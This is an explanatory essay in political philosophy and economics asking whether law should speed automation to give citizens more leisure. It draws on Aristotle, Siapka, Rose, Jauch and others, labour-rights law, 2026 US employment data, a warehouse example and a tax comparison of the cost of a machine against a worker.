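# Should law encourage automation to give citizens more leisure, rather than protect work?

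## The question and the terms it uses

Whether law should encourage automation is a question in political philosophy, and the answer depends heavily on economics. People who answer yes hold that a good society gives its citizens leisure and has no reason to preserve jobs for their own sake, so legislators should welcome machines that do the work and help to introduce them. The idea has a long history. Aristotle ranked leisure above work, and the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that technical progress would cut the working week to fifteen hours by 2030. More recently, the legal scholar Anastasia Siapka argued in *AI-driven Automation as a Pre-condition for Eudaimonia* (2024) that mass automation by AI is desirable because it would help people flourish and take up leisure. In *AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Siapka describes the result as a post-work society, in which paid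 work has a small place in most people's lives, on the condition that automation raises productivity and people share in the prosperity.

Most public argument about automation concerns forecasts of how many jobs will be lost, and how soon. The economist David Spencer, in *Automation and Well-Being* (2022), points to a different question: whether technology *should* reduce work and give people more leisure. A forecast doesn't settle this question, because people may want law to hasten mass automation or to hinder it, whether they expect it next year or decades from now.

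A legislature can take three broad courses. It can encourage automation, for instance by making machines cheaper for firms to buy. It can stay neutral and let each firm choose between people and machines on cost. Or it can protect jobs, by making it expensive or unlawful to replace workers, or by hiring displaced people itself. Staying neutral would take more than leaving the law unchanged. Existing employment rules already add to the cost of human labour, as the labour lawyer Cynthia Estlund points out in *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), and so give firms a reason to automate.

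### Three claims that need separate arguments

The case for encouraging automation usually combines claims about what is good, what law is for, and what works.

The claim about what is good is that leisure is better than work. This is easier to defend if it means that most people, as things now stand, would live better with less work and more leisure. A surgeon who loves operating could be a counterexample to the stronger claim that every hour of leisure is better than every hour of work. Many writers on automation reject even the weaker claim. According to Spencer, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee regard work as beneficial in itself. They want policies that create jobs and prepare people for them, and they reject a basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of need or work) because it does not provide work.

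Someone who thinks leisure is better than work may still deny that law should promote it. On a familiar liberal view, each person should decide how to divide their life between money and time, and legislators should keep that choice open. Estlund has some sympathy with this view, and sees it as an advantage of a possible future if people can choose different mixes of labour, leisure and income.

Estlund likes the goal of more leisure but disputes the claim that encouraging automation is the way to reach it. In one world that Estlund sketches with obvious sympathy, everyone can meet basic needs while working no more than thirty hours a week for forty weeks a year. That comes to 1,200 hours, against about 2,000 for a forty-hour job with two weeks off. But Estlund thinks faster automation would make such a world harder to build, because retraining and job creation cannot keep up when jobs vanish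 quickly, and growing misery and resentment make it harder to have a serious political debate about sharing the gains. Estlund therefore looks for ways to slow the job-destroying side of automation without losing its other benefits. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whom Estlund cites, also hope for a society with far less work, but they want automation to move faster. They call for large wage rises partly because expensive labour speeds automation up.

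People can also favour automation without valuing leisure. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, has argued that firms automate too slowly to capture the available gains, and that ageing societies need those gains for growth. A legislature could subsidise robots for that reason and take all of the benefit as extra output, without shortening anyone's working week.

### A warehouse clerk

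Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do. A job consists of several tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them.

Suppose five clerks each work forty hours a week in a warehouse, checking in deliveries, counting stock and typing up shipments. The firm buys scanners and software that do the counting and typing, which used to take each clerk eight hours a week. The warehouse now needs 160 hours of clerks' time a week instead of 200. What happens to the other forty hours depends on the firm, the clerks' bargaining power and the law.

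The firm may dismiss one clerk and keep the other four at forty hours, so that all the time the software saved goes to someone who has just lost a wage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find another job, and that workers aged 35 and over fare worst.

The firm may instead reassign the clerk to the loading dock or to correcting the software's errors. The clerk's hours then stay the same, but the work may get better or worse. Spencer describes how machines can remove the dull parts of a job and leave more time for the interesting ones, but can also take away tasks that a worker valued or the freedom to decide how to do them.

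A third possibility is that the clerks end up working harder. If the firm keeps all five on forty hours and moves a quarter more goods, they need not work any harder, but they gain no time. If it aims to move half as much again as before, they have to work faster than they did before the software came. There is some evidence that this happens. Spencer cites research which found that work has become more intense, in part because of technology. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, relays a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who do not. That figure needs some caution, because it comes from a vendor and because people with heavy workloads may simply be quicker to turn to AI.

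Finally, all five clerks may go down to thirty-two hours, which is the outcome supporters of the proposal have in mind. At the old hourly rate, each clerk loses a fifth of the weekly wage. Keeping the weekly wage the same means raising the hourly rate by a quarter, and then the firm has paid for software and saved nothing on wages. Firms do not rush to offer this, because dismissing one clerk cuts the wage bill by a fifth.

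The example also shows why these terms need strict definitions. Work means paid employment or self-employment. A clerk who gives up Fridays to nurse a sick parent is therefore doing less work, but may well be more tired. Free time is what remains of the week after paid work, housework, care and bodily needs such as sleep, so those Fridays do not add to it. Leisure is the part of free time that a person spends on activities chosen for their own sake, such as fishing, choir practice or reading history. The dismissed clerk who spends the day applying for jobs has a good deal of free time but perhaps no more leisure than before.

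Standard economic theory makes none of these distinctions and treats all time away from work as leisure. Spencer objects that this classifies unemployment as a leisure activity that people freely choose. Estlund likewise argues that leisure without enough household income is just the poverty and malaise of long-term unemployment. Many leisure statistics nevertheless use the broad definition, so a rise in "leisure" can mean that more people are enjoying themselves or that more people are out of work.

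### What law already promises

Existing law supports both sides of the argument. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, sets out rights to work, to free choice of employment, to just and favourable conditions, and to protection against unemployment. Article 24 adds a right to rest and leisure, including reasonable limits on working hours and regular paid holidays.

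The Declaration is not a treaty, but states took on binding duties in later agreements. Utrecht University's *Article 23* calls the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights the most important human-rights treaty for the right to work. Article 6 of the Covenant obliges the states that have joined it to take steps towards full and productive employment, and Article 7 repeats the right to rest and leisure. The Employment Policy Convention of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, commits its parties to an active policy of full, productive and freely chosen employment. The European Union's founding treaty lists full employment among the Union's aims. The United States never ratified the Covenant, but its Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 made full employment a national goal and set an interim target of 4% unemployment.

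No comparable body of law sets a goal of less work. Estlund gives part of the American history behind this. Organised labour had made shorter hours a central aim for most of a century. In the 1930s, and again after the Second World War, union leaders and officials of Roosevelt's New Deal debated whether to keep pressing for them. Most chose to press instead for more jobs and higher incomes, with the government hiring surplus workers if necessary. The relatively few women in that debate tended to favour cutting hours further.

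The two rights conflict less than one might expect. Full employment is measured by how many people have jobs, not by how long they work, so five clerks working thirty-two hours a week are as fully employed as five working forty. A legislature could therefore shorten everyone's week considerably and stay within Article 23. Article 24 reads mainly as a protection for people who have a job, since a paid holiday presupposes an employer. HRE USA, a network of human-rights educators, lists rest and leisure among the rights that depend on the right to dignified work. But a policy that automates the clerks' jobs away and offers nothing in their place is hard to reconcile with Article 23.

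The sociologist Riccardo Campa argues in *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work* that the Declaration also counts against neutrality, because a theory that leaves jobs to supply and demand alone clearly contradicts it. This seems right, but a state could leave firms free to automate and still protect the people who lose their jobs, through benefits, retraining or public employment. The phrase "protection against unemployment" is broad enough to cover much of this. The Declaration rules out indifference to the unemployed, but it does not obviously require a state to save any particular job.

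### Employment at the end of 2026

By late 2026 AI had visibly hurt hiring in a few American occupations but had little effect on the national totals. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, exactly the target of the 1978 Act. The rate had fallen partly because people left the labour force, and employers shed a net 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Layoffs in September came to 1.6 million, or 1% of payrolls, which is historically low, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, attributes the damage to stagnant hiring instead. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That averages about 5,000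 a month and excludes jobs that firms never advertised or quietly let lapse. The monthly figures vary widely, and a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished. Young people have probably fared worse than the totals suggest. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Goldman expects larger effects after 2027, and one of its economists estimates that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers. The average working week in private firms was 34.4 hours in November, according to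 the official figures that Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reproduces, which is more than twice what Keynes had forecast for 2030.

### The links in the argument

The case for encouraging automation needs several things to be true together, and the warehouse shows where each could fail.

1. **Law should aim at leisure.** If it should not, a bill to speed up the warehouse's software needs some other justification, such as growth.
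2. **Law can speed automation.** A tax break for scanners that the firm would have bought anyway changes nothing except the firm's tax bill.
3. **Automation can free time.** It frees none if the same five clerks stay for the same forty hours and move more goods.
4. **People can share the freed time and income.** Otherwise one clerk gets all the spare hours and the firm's owners get the money.
5. **People can live well with what they receive.** That depends on what the job gave the clerks besides pay, and on what they do with a free Friday.

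The argument as it stands fails if any of these premises is false, but some failures are easier to fix than others. If firms do not voluntarily turn higher productivity into shorter hours, a statute might make them do so. If the gains go to a few owners, taxes and transfers can redistribute some of the money. There is no similar fix if the law should not promote leisure at all.

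## Why law might aim at leisure

The claim that legislators should aim at leisure goes back to the last two books of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle argued that people work in order to have leisure, just as they fight wars in order to have peace. He reasoned that what people do for the sake of something else is worth less than the thing they do it for, so leisure ranks above work. He also held that a city and its citizens have the same end, and that the legislator should therefore direct "all his military and other measures to the provision of leisure" and to peace (translation reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*).

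Leisure in this argument means activities worth doing for their own sake, rather than rest. The Greek word for being busy, *ascholia*, literally means a lack of leisure. In the third chapter of Book VIII of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that people should not spend their leisure on amusement, because amusement would then be the purpose of life. He compares amusement to a medicine that tired people take so that they can go back to work. His main example of a proper leisure activity is music. Greek schools usually taught reading and writing, drawing, gymnastics and music. Aristotle saw practical uses for all of these except music, and he concluded that earlier generations had taught it to give free people something worthwhile to do with their leisure.

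A legislator therefore has to educate people for leisure as well as provide it. Aristotle thought that most military states were safe while at war but collapsed once they had won an empire, because nobody had taught their citizens how to live in peace. He thought people need courage and endurance for work, philosophy for leisure, and justice and temperance for both. Justice and temperance matter more in leisure, because war imposes discipline while comfort tends to make people insolent. He would give little support to a policy that gave people free time but did nothing about education.

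The argument is weakest where it moves from "people work for the sake of leisure" to "leisure is better than work". That step holds for work that people do only as a means. But Aristotle himself says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people choose some things, such as honour and pleasure, both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness. A surgeon may well value operating both for its own sake and as a means, so the argument ranks leisure above much work but not all of it.

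### The self-moving shuttle

Slaves did much of the work that gave Athenian citizens their leisure. Aristotle explained why he thought this necessary in a passage of the Politics (Book I, chapter 4) that writers on automation often cite. He argued that if a shuttle (which carries thread across a loom) could weave by itself, and a plectrum could play the lyre, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Such tools existed only in legend, so he concluded that households needed slaves.

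The obvious objection is that an ideal of leisure built on slavery deserves no place in modern law. Aristotle also excluded workers from his ideal city, as *Human flourishing and labour* (2020) points out. In Book VII of the *Politics*, he denies citizenship to craftsmen, traders and farmers because he thought their way of life was bad for virtue or left no time for it.

This objection counts against Aristotle's way of distributing leisure more than against leisure itself. If machines can weave, the reason he gave for slavery disappears, and everyone could have the leisure he reserved for a few. But people still do unpleasant work behind the machines. *AI as threat or friend to workers?* (Siapka 2026) mentions the gig workers whose notoriously machine-like labour keeps AI systems running. If leisure in rich countries depended on large numbers of these workers, then even though they were not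 slaves, some people would again be toiling for the leisure of others.

The objection also casts doubt on Aristotle's low opinion of work. He believed that working at someone else's direction degrades the mind, and he included musicians who perform for other people's enjoyment. The classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas reject this belief but keep much of the rest of his outlook. In *Work, Play, Reality*, they agree that much work has been dull, repetitive and exhausting, and they hope that AI will eliminate it. But they think work is a profoundly important setting for human fulfilment, and they want the work that remains to express human excellence. So an Aristotelian can support automating drudgery and still oppose a post-work society. The disagreement over such a society is largely about whether people can find the goods of work elsewhere.

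### Solum's theory of legislation

Virtue jurisprudence is the theory that the purpose of law is to help people acquire and exercise the virtues. It brings Aristotle's view of legislation into modern legal thought. In *Flourishing, Virtue, and Common Good Constitutionalism* (2023), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum defines flourishing as a whole life of rational and social activities that express the human excellences. Pleasure often accompanies such a life but is not enough for flourishing. Solum concludes that legislation should promote peace, health and prosperity, help people acquire the virtues, and create opportunities for meaningful work and recreation.

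"Recreation" here covers all rational and social activity outside employment, including gardening, religion and perhaps fantasy baseball, so it is close to leisure. Governments might promote it by building parks and teaching music, sport and chess in schools, or might leave it to the market. Solum calls work good when it involves solving problems and dealing with other people. Solum notes that machines and AI may take over routine tasks that involve neither, and thinks legislators should consider the supply of good work when they make decisions about investment in technology. In the warehouse, this is a reason to favour software that does the counting and typing, and to hesitate over software that handles the clerks' conversations with drivers and suppliers and leaves the clerks with the lifting.

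Solum's argument only partly supports the claim that law should aim at leisure. Solum treats work and recreation as comparable, and expects some citizens to choose absorbing jobs while others avoid long hours. Moving people from good work to good recreation would therefore bring no obvious gain. The case for more leisure then depends on how bad existing jobs are, because people who spend the day on drudgery would flourish more if they spent less time on it. Solum also stipulates the definition of flourishing instead of defending it, and assumes without argument that what is good for humans depends on human nature, much as flying and hunting are part of a good life for an eagle.

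### Siapka's argument for automation

Siapka joins Aristotle's high view of leisure to virtue jurisprudence, and adds automation as the way to get there. The argument can take this form:

1. People live well when they flourish, which means exercising their human capacities over a whole life.
2. Flourishing requires leisure, in which people do fulfilling things for their own sake.
3. Work, at least as it is now, takes up the time and energy that leisure needs, and is not valuable enough to make up for this.
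4. Mass automation would give people time and resources for leisure, provided that productivity rises and people share in the prosperity.
5. So mass automation is desirable on that condition.
6. The purpose of law is to help people flourish, so law should help to bring about both mass automation and the sharing of its gains.

This is a reconstruction, and its last step is firmer than the wording of Siapka, who draws on virtue jurisprudence to explore what the desirability of automation *may* imply for the legal order. That step needs support in any case, because something can be desirable without being a matter for law, and law might have a better way to promote it.

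Automation could also weaken the virtues that the Aristotelian part of the argument relies on. Siapka's doctoral project began in 2020 with the working hypothesis that automation weakens the virtues but makes contemplation easier (researchportal.be, *Legal responses to the AI-driven work automation*). Aristotle thought that people become patient or just by repeatedly acting patiently or justly, and many people get much of their practice at work. A nurse who deals with frightened patients every day has to be patient. If automation removed these occasions, people might gain time for the best activities but lose some of the character they need to use it well. Families, sports clubs and local politics also offer practice, but only to people who take part in them. Siapka proposed to look for individual and collective remedies, including training and better conditions set by legislators.

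By 2026 Siapka was defending a similar conclusion with a different theory, the capability approach, which judges policies by what people are really able to do and be. Money alone is a poor measure of this. Two dismissed clerks may receive the same benefit, but one can join a choir and the other has to stay at home with a sick parent. On this approach the state should bring every citizen up to a threshold of capability, and Siapka includes capabilities for both meaningful work and leisure. Leisure matters partly because people need time to take part in politics. Automation is desirable if it helps to produce the prosperity and free time for this, or if it replaces dangerous and dehumanising work, but undesirable if firms use it only to get more output from the same workers.

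This version is easier to defend, because a capability is an opportunity that people can decline. It also supports a weaker conclusion. Siapka suggests that citizens might have a legal right to meaningful work as well as leisure. A society could honour that right even if most people chose to stay in jobs, and it would become a post-work society only if most people chose leisure.

### The charge of utopianism

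Many critics dismiss the idea of a post-work society as utopian. The word can mean that something will never happen, but after the Second World War it also came to suggest danger. Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin thought that attempts to build an ideal society led to tyranny. Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", which meant removing particular miseries one step at a time. On that view, legislators should address unsafe warehouses and unpaid overtime before they plan for a post-work society.

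Siapka's 2023 chapter, *Towards a Post-Work "Utopia"*, addresses the charge that this aim is utopian, and Siapka's later essay *AI and the Future of Work* gives several replies. Calling an idea utopian stops people from examining whether it could work. A legislature that dealt only with urgent misery would never pursue a greater good, because there will always be more misery to address. Siapka also borrows a point from the philosopher John Rawls, that without some ideal nobody can tell what small steps are meant to lead to. The limits of what is feasible are also open to dispute, because apart from the laws of physics, much of what looks fixed is convention, and some people have an interest in presenting it as fixed.

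Recent history gives some support to this last reply. Autonomy's *Post-Work* (2025), an account of how a book on the subject came about, recalls that post-work demands were on the fringes in 2017 and 2018, and that the four-day week has since become common sense to many people. *Labour Law Beyond Growth and Productivism* (2024), the introduction to the collection *Labour Law Utopias*, explains that some labour lawyers now deliberately use utopia as a method for developing proposals. But a four-day week is a much smaller change than a post-work society, so its popularity is little evidence of how feasible the larger change is.

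Rawls's point is also limited, because an ideal can show where to go without showing that each step toward it is an improvement. A country that automated half its jobs and then failed to agree on how to share the income would be closer to a post-work society in one respect, but might become a worse place to live. Estlund fears this outcome from fast automation. Siapka can consistently answer that the vision includes shared prosperity, so it excludes automation without sharing. That answer depends heavily on the order in which legislators act.

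### Should the state rank ways of living?

Many liberals hold that the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, because citizens reasonably disagree about how to live but must all obey its laws and pay its taxes. Suppose a legislature subsidises warehouse software because it considers leisure better than work. A clerk who would rather work long hours and buy a bigger house must then help pay for the subsidy, and the only justification is that the clerk has the wrong priorities.

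Perfectionists, who think that the state may promote good ways of living, have two main replies. One, from Solum, is that a definite view of flourishing leaves plenty of room for choice, since some people will devote themselves to art or religion and others to family or a demanding job. In *Virtue as the End of Law* (2018), Solum adds that law can encourage virtue without requiring it, and discourage vice without prohibiting it. This removes much of the worry about coercion, but the clerk still pays the tax. Solum's reply also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the theory to promote leisure. If a life of absorbing work counts as just as good as a life of leisure, the theory gives no reason to favour leisure, but if leisure counts as better, the clerk's complaint still applies.

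The other reply is that existing law is not neutral either. Governments adopt full employment as a goal and make many benefits conditional on looking for a job. A consistent neutralist can accept this and conclude that these laws also need a better justification. The philosopher Andrew Levine argued along these lines in *Fairness to Idleness* (1995). Welfare states commonly support people who want a job and cannot find one, but not people who do not want one. Levine argued that this treats a taste for work as more worthy than a taste for idleness, so liberals who believe in neutrality have reason to accept a right not to work, with public support for those who exercise it.

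The usual answer to Levine appeals to fairness rather than the worth of idleness. Rawls held that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves, because others would otherwise have to work for them. Whether citizens have such a duty is a large question about income. Automation lightens the burden of supporting a surfer, since producing the surfer's food and clothes takes less human labour, but it does not remove the burden while people still have to do some of the work.

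Liberals can criticize bad jobs while staying neutral about what makes a good life. Joseph Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, considers complaints that AI at work reduces autonomy or makes workers feel alienated. Political liberals cannot rely on the full moral theories behind these complaints, because reasonable citizens reject them. But Place argues that the same concerns often bear on what Rawls called the moral powers, the capacities to act justly and to form and pursue one's own view of a good life. Liberals can therefore support a social minimum and a say for workers in how firms are run, and still let people accept a duller job for better pay.

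### Free time as a matter of justice

The philosopher Julie Rose, in *Free Time* (2016), argues that citizens are entitled to free time on principles that liberals already accept. People need time, as they need money, to pursue whatever ends they have. Someone who is free to worship but has no time to do so can't make much use of that freedom. She concludes that a just society must give everyone a fair share of free time, and that it can do so without judging whether they spend it on philosophy, television or a second job.

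Rose defines free time as the time people do not *have to* spend meeting their own and their dependants' basic needs, through paid work, housework or personal care. This definition is broader than the one used in time-use surveys because it includes hours that people choose to spend on extra work. Suppose a cleaner earns £10 an hour and a lawyer earns £100, and each needs £400 a week for basic needs and 80 hours for sleep, personal care and housework. The cleaner has to work 40 hours, which leaves 48 of the week's 168 hours free. The lawyer has to work only four, which leaves 84. If the lawyer works 60 hours out of ambition, a time-use survey will record 28 free hours, but the lawyer still has 84 by Rose's definition.

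Differences like this lead Lucas Stanczyk, in *Free Time and Economic Class* (2017), to ask how much free time people of different classes really have on Rose's definition. They also show that the argument supports automation that makes necessities cheaper, even if people work as long as before. If machines halved the cost of necessities, the cleaner would have 20 more hours of free time in Rose's sense, even if the cleaner still worked 40 hours and spent the extra money. Cheaper food and housing would do as much for a fair distribution of free time as a shorter working week.

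Rose argues that redistributing money is not enough, because some people cannot turn money into time. A severely disabled person may have to spend many hours on personal care that nobody else can do for them. The reviewer of *Free Time* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepts that this may be true, but doubts that Rose or any other liberal egalitarian can fix it, since bringing some people up to a fair share of free time may be impossible at any cost. Inflexible jobs are a better example for a legislature. A worker with few skills may find only a job with a fixed 60-hour week, and a tax credit will not shorten that week to 40 hours.

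Liberals also differ over how much free time to guarantee. Rawls suggested counting leisure alongside income when deciding who is worst off. Blain Neufeld (2018), in *Justice and Leisure Time*, would first guarantee everyone a minimum amount of leisure, then distribute the rest by Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

Rose also argues that it matters when people have free time. In a review of the book, Douglas Bamford (2015) describes how Rose defends Sunday closing laws on the ground that citizens cannot really exercise their freedom to associate unless they have free time together. Her defence doesn't appeal to religion or to the value of rest. If the five warehouse clerks each get a different weekday off, they have more free time but still can't form a football team. Automation might ease the conflict with customers who want to shop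 on Sunday, since an automated shop could open without taking the day from a cashier.

### Jauch's welfare argument

A legislature might also promote free time simply because people would be better off with more of it. Malte Jauch, in *The Welfare Argument for Free Time Protection* (2024), starts from an older argument by the philosopher G. A. Cohen and others, and restates it in premises:

1. Modern economies are so productive that people could work less.
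2. Capitalist competition prevents this.
3. People would enjoy more welfare in a system where everyone worked less.
4. A society with more welfare is better, other things being equal.

The conclusion is that present economic systems are open to objection, because a feasible alternative would make people better off. Jauch thinks the premises about competition and welfare both need more support than Cohen gave them. If workers wanted shorter hours, one would expect some firms to attract them by offering shorter hours at lower pay. Perhaps people work as much as they do because they prefer the money.

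To explain why firms may not offer shorter hours, Jauch imagines a new semiconductor that doubles every microchip maker's productivity. Each firm could then halve its employees' hours or double its output. Larger output lowers the cost of each chip and may give the firm more power over prices, so firms that expand can undercut firms that shorten the week. A firm that would rather save on labour usually does better to dismiss people than to cut everyone's hours, because each employee brings fixed costs such as equipment and social security. Jauch calls the result an output bias. A milder form would persist even if workers owned all the firms, because a cooperative that chose leisure could still lose customers to one that chose output. The bias is not universal. A labour-intensive vegetable farm, for example, might buy a tractor to reduce labour rather than to grow more vegetables.

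Because of the output bias, people may be working more than they would choose, but it doesn't follow that working less would be better for them. Jauch therefore imagines people choosing rules for their society behind a partial veil of ignorance. They know their own goals and how rich the society is, but not their gender, what they can earn, or whether they will inherit money. They want their whole lives, including old age, to go as well as possible. They can choose rules that favour income, rules that turn all future productivity gains into free time, or a mixture.

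Rules that favour income have advantages. People could spend the money on either goods or time, for example by paying a babysitter, and an ageing society needs output to support its pensioners. But Jauch thinks that the harm to third parties makes the mixture the better choice. Overwork makes people ill at public expense, and by one estimate job strain costs Germany €28 billion a year. Firms that depend on selling more have a reason to make products that wear out. Production also uses energy, and by another estimate Europeans would consume 15% to 30% more of it if they worked American hours.

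These harms are a good reason to act, but not always by shortening working hours. A carbon tax deals with emissions more directly, and longer compulsory guarantees would discourage companies from making products that break. Overwork is the best argument for shorter hours, because long hours cause the harm.

Jauch rejects a post-work society on weaker grounds. People can use money to help others, travel or support a political cause, and more money always advances these aims further. Jauch concludes that money does not have diminishing returns once welfare includes such aims. This does not follow, because a second million pounds may do some good but much less than the first. Jauch accepts elsewhere in the article that an increase in output tends to add less welfare in a rich society than in a poor one. If so, people behind the veil should want to take a larger share of productivity gains as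 free time as their society gets richer. They might never choose to take all the gains as free time, but in a very rich society the result could look much like a post-work society.

### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is structurally bad. Danaher means that labour markets in most developed countries have settled into a pattern that harms many workers, is getting worse, and is very hard to reform. Employers have too much power over employees, stable jobs are giving way to precarious ones, and pay is badly unequal. Work also spreads into evenings and weekends, and surveys find many people unhappy in their jobs. Danaher does not claim that every job is bad for the person who has it, so a contented employee can accept the argument.

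If Danaher is right, people have a reason to welcome automation without agreeing on what makes a life good. Most people dislike being at the mercy of a boss, whatever else they want. But most of these faults come from how societies organise work, and unions or labour laws can reduce some of them. Danaher answers that reform is very hard. Sharing the gains of automation is also a reform, though, and many of the same firms would probably resist it. The transition may even make the faults worse for a time because, as Siapka points out, workers who expect a machine to replace them are more likely to accept poor pay and conditions.

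### Why not shorten hours directly?

Even if one of these arguments shows that law should aim at leisure, or at fair access to it, that alone does not show that law should encourage automation. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* sets out the tempting inference that if a future without much work would be an unqualified good, perhaps people today should maximise technological development to bring it about. But a legislature could also give people more free time by shortening the working week.

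The best reply is that somebody has to produce the goods. If the five warehouse clerks go from 40 hours to 32 without new software, the firm loses 40 of its 200 weekly hours and has to move fewer goods or hire more people. One firm may be able to hire, but a whole country near full employment cannot find a quarter more workers, so it would have to accept lower output, except where rested workers got more done per hour. The software lets the clerks take the time off with no loss of output. This is Aristotle's point about the shuttle, that without machines one person's leisure means either going without something or having somebody else make it.

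Automation can also remove bad work, while a shorter week only reduces the time people spend on it. Sorting waste by hand four days a week is better than doing it five days, but having a machine do it is better still. This matters most to those, like Siapka and Solum, who care about the quality of work as well as the amount.

Neither reply shows that rich countries need *faster* automation to have more leisure. Britain could have taken much of its 29-fold gain in prosperity as free time, and Jauch's account of the output bias suggests why it didn't take more. Countries also use their wealth differently. Jauch reports that Dutch workers average 1,417 hours a year and Greek workers 1,872, a gap of more than eleven 40-hour weeks. The Netherlands is richer, which explains part of the difference, but it also makes good part-time jobs much easier to get. A right to a four-day week would change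 what the microchip firms do with the machines they already have, whereas a subsidy for machines, in an economy with a strong output bias, may give them another reason to expand or dismiss people.

The argument from leisure supports encouraging automation where low output or unavoidable drudgery keeps people from having more free time. Where people lack free time because firms and markets turn every productivity gain into more goods, rules about hours and income have to come before automation, or at least accompany it. The two policies may also reinforce each other, because a shorter week at the same weekly pay raises the hourly cost of labour and so encourages firms to automate.

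## How law speeds or slows automation

A firm usually automates a task when a machine costs less than the people who do it. Law can change either cost. It can also require a human for the task regardless of cost, or make it expensive to dismiss someone whose task a machine has taken over. Legislators rarely adopt such rules with automation in mind. They levy payroll taxes to pay for pensions and grant write-offs to encourage investment, but both also affect how many clerks a warehouse employs.

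### One machine and one worker

Economists use this formula for the yearly cost of owning a machine:

p(r + δ)(1 − τz) / (1 − τ)

Here p is the price of the machine, r the yearly return investors require, δ the share of its value the machine loses each year, and τ the tax rate on profits. The last term, z, is the present value of the tax write-offs for each dollar spent. A firm can deduct the price of a machine from its taxable profits, but the law may make it spread the deduction over several years, and later deductions are worth less than immediate ones. Under full expensing the firm deducts the whole price at once, so z is 1. If it has to deduct a fifth of the price at the end of each of the next five years, and discounts at 8%, z is about 0.8.

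Suppose a machine costs $200,000 and loses 15% of its value a year, investors require an 8% return, and the profit tax is 21%, the American federal rate. Without the tax, the machine would have to earn 23% of its price, or $46,000 a year. Full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole price immediately, leaves that figure unchanged because the government in effect pays 21% of the price and then takes 21% of the earnings. With slower write-offs, the government takes the same share of the earnings but contributes less at the start, so the machine has to earn about $48,400 a year.

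A worker who can do the same job earns $44,000, and the employer's 7.65% share of American payroll tax brings the cost to $47,366.

| Tax rules | Machine | Worker | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expensing, payroll tax | $46,000 | $47,366 | Machine |
| Slower write-offs, payroll tax | $48,400 | $47,366 | Worker |
| Full expensing, no payroll tax | $46,000 | $44,000 | Worker |
| Slower write-offs, no payroll tax | $48,400 | $44,000 | Worker |

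Buying the machine saves the firm money only when full expensing and payroll tax both apply, and the saving is then $1,366 a year. But the machine uses $46,000 a year of resources that could have gone elsewhere, and the worker was willing to do the job for $44,000. Unless the worker's time is worth more than the wage, the switch wastes at least $2,000 a year.

### When free time is worth more than the wage

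This sum already includes the worker's free time, valued at the wage the worker accepts for giving it up. A person who takes a job for $44,000 apparently values the time at no more than that. Encouraging the machine for the sake of leisure is worthwhile only if the freed time is worth over $46,000, so supporters have to explain why the time could be worth more than the wage the worker accepted.

One possible reason is that people with no savings may need the job to keep their home. The wage they accept is a poor measure of how they would value their time if they were secure. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) models a planner who wants to maximise total welfare as machines produce more and more income. The planner phases out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare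 systems that force such people to work, which takes up their time but produces very little.

A worker's need justifies encouraging the machine only if the worker gets an income from somewhere else, because a clerk who loses both job and wage is needier than before. If people in the clerk's position did have another income, the law might not need to encourage the machine. For example, if nobody would then do the job for less than $50,000, the machine would be cheaper in every row of the table, and the firm would buy it without a subsidy.

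Rigid hours are another possible reason. Suppose the job is forty hours a week or nothing, and pays about $21 an hour. The worker values the free time given up at $15 an hour for the first thirty hours and $35 an hour for the last ten, which take up evenings with the children. That totals $41,600 a year, less than the pay, so the worker takes the job. Replacing the whole job would cost $46,000 a year, more than the free time is worth. But a machine that did a quarter of the job for $11,500 a year would free ten hours a week, worth $18,200 a year to the worker. The argument supports machines that do part of a job, as long as the worker can keep the rest of it.

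People may also work long hours to keep up with each other. If someone spends part of their salary on a bigger house than the neighbours have, the neighbours feel poorer and may work more. A worker might value the freed time at only $43,000, but if working less also spares other people $4,000 worth of this pressure, the total benefit is $47,000. Nobody can measure the $4,000 with much confidence. A higher tax on large incomes or luxury houses would also address the problem more directly than a tax break for machines.

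### Write-offs for equipment

The US tax law of 2017 let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, but the share they could deduct fell to 80% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025 and extended it to many new factory buildings. All of these rules apply equally to machines that replace workers and machines that help them work better.

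Firms respond to such rules. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) reviews estimates of how much more firms invest when they keep more of the return after tax. A 1% rise in the share they keep typically raises investment by 0.5% to 1%, though one study estimates about 1.5%.

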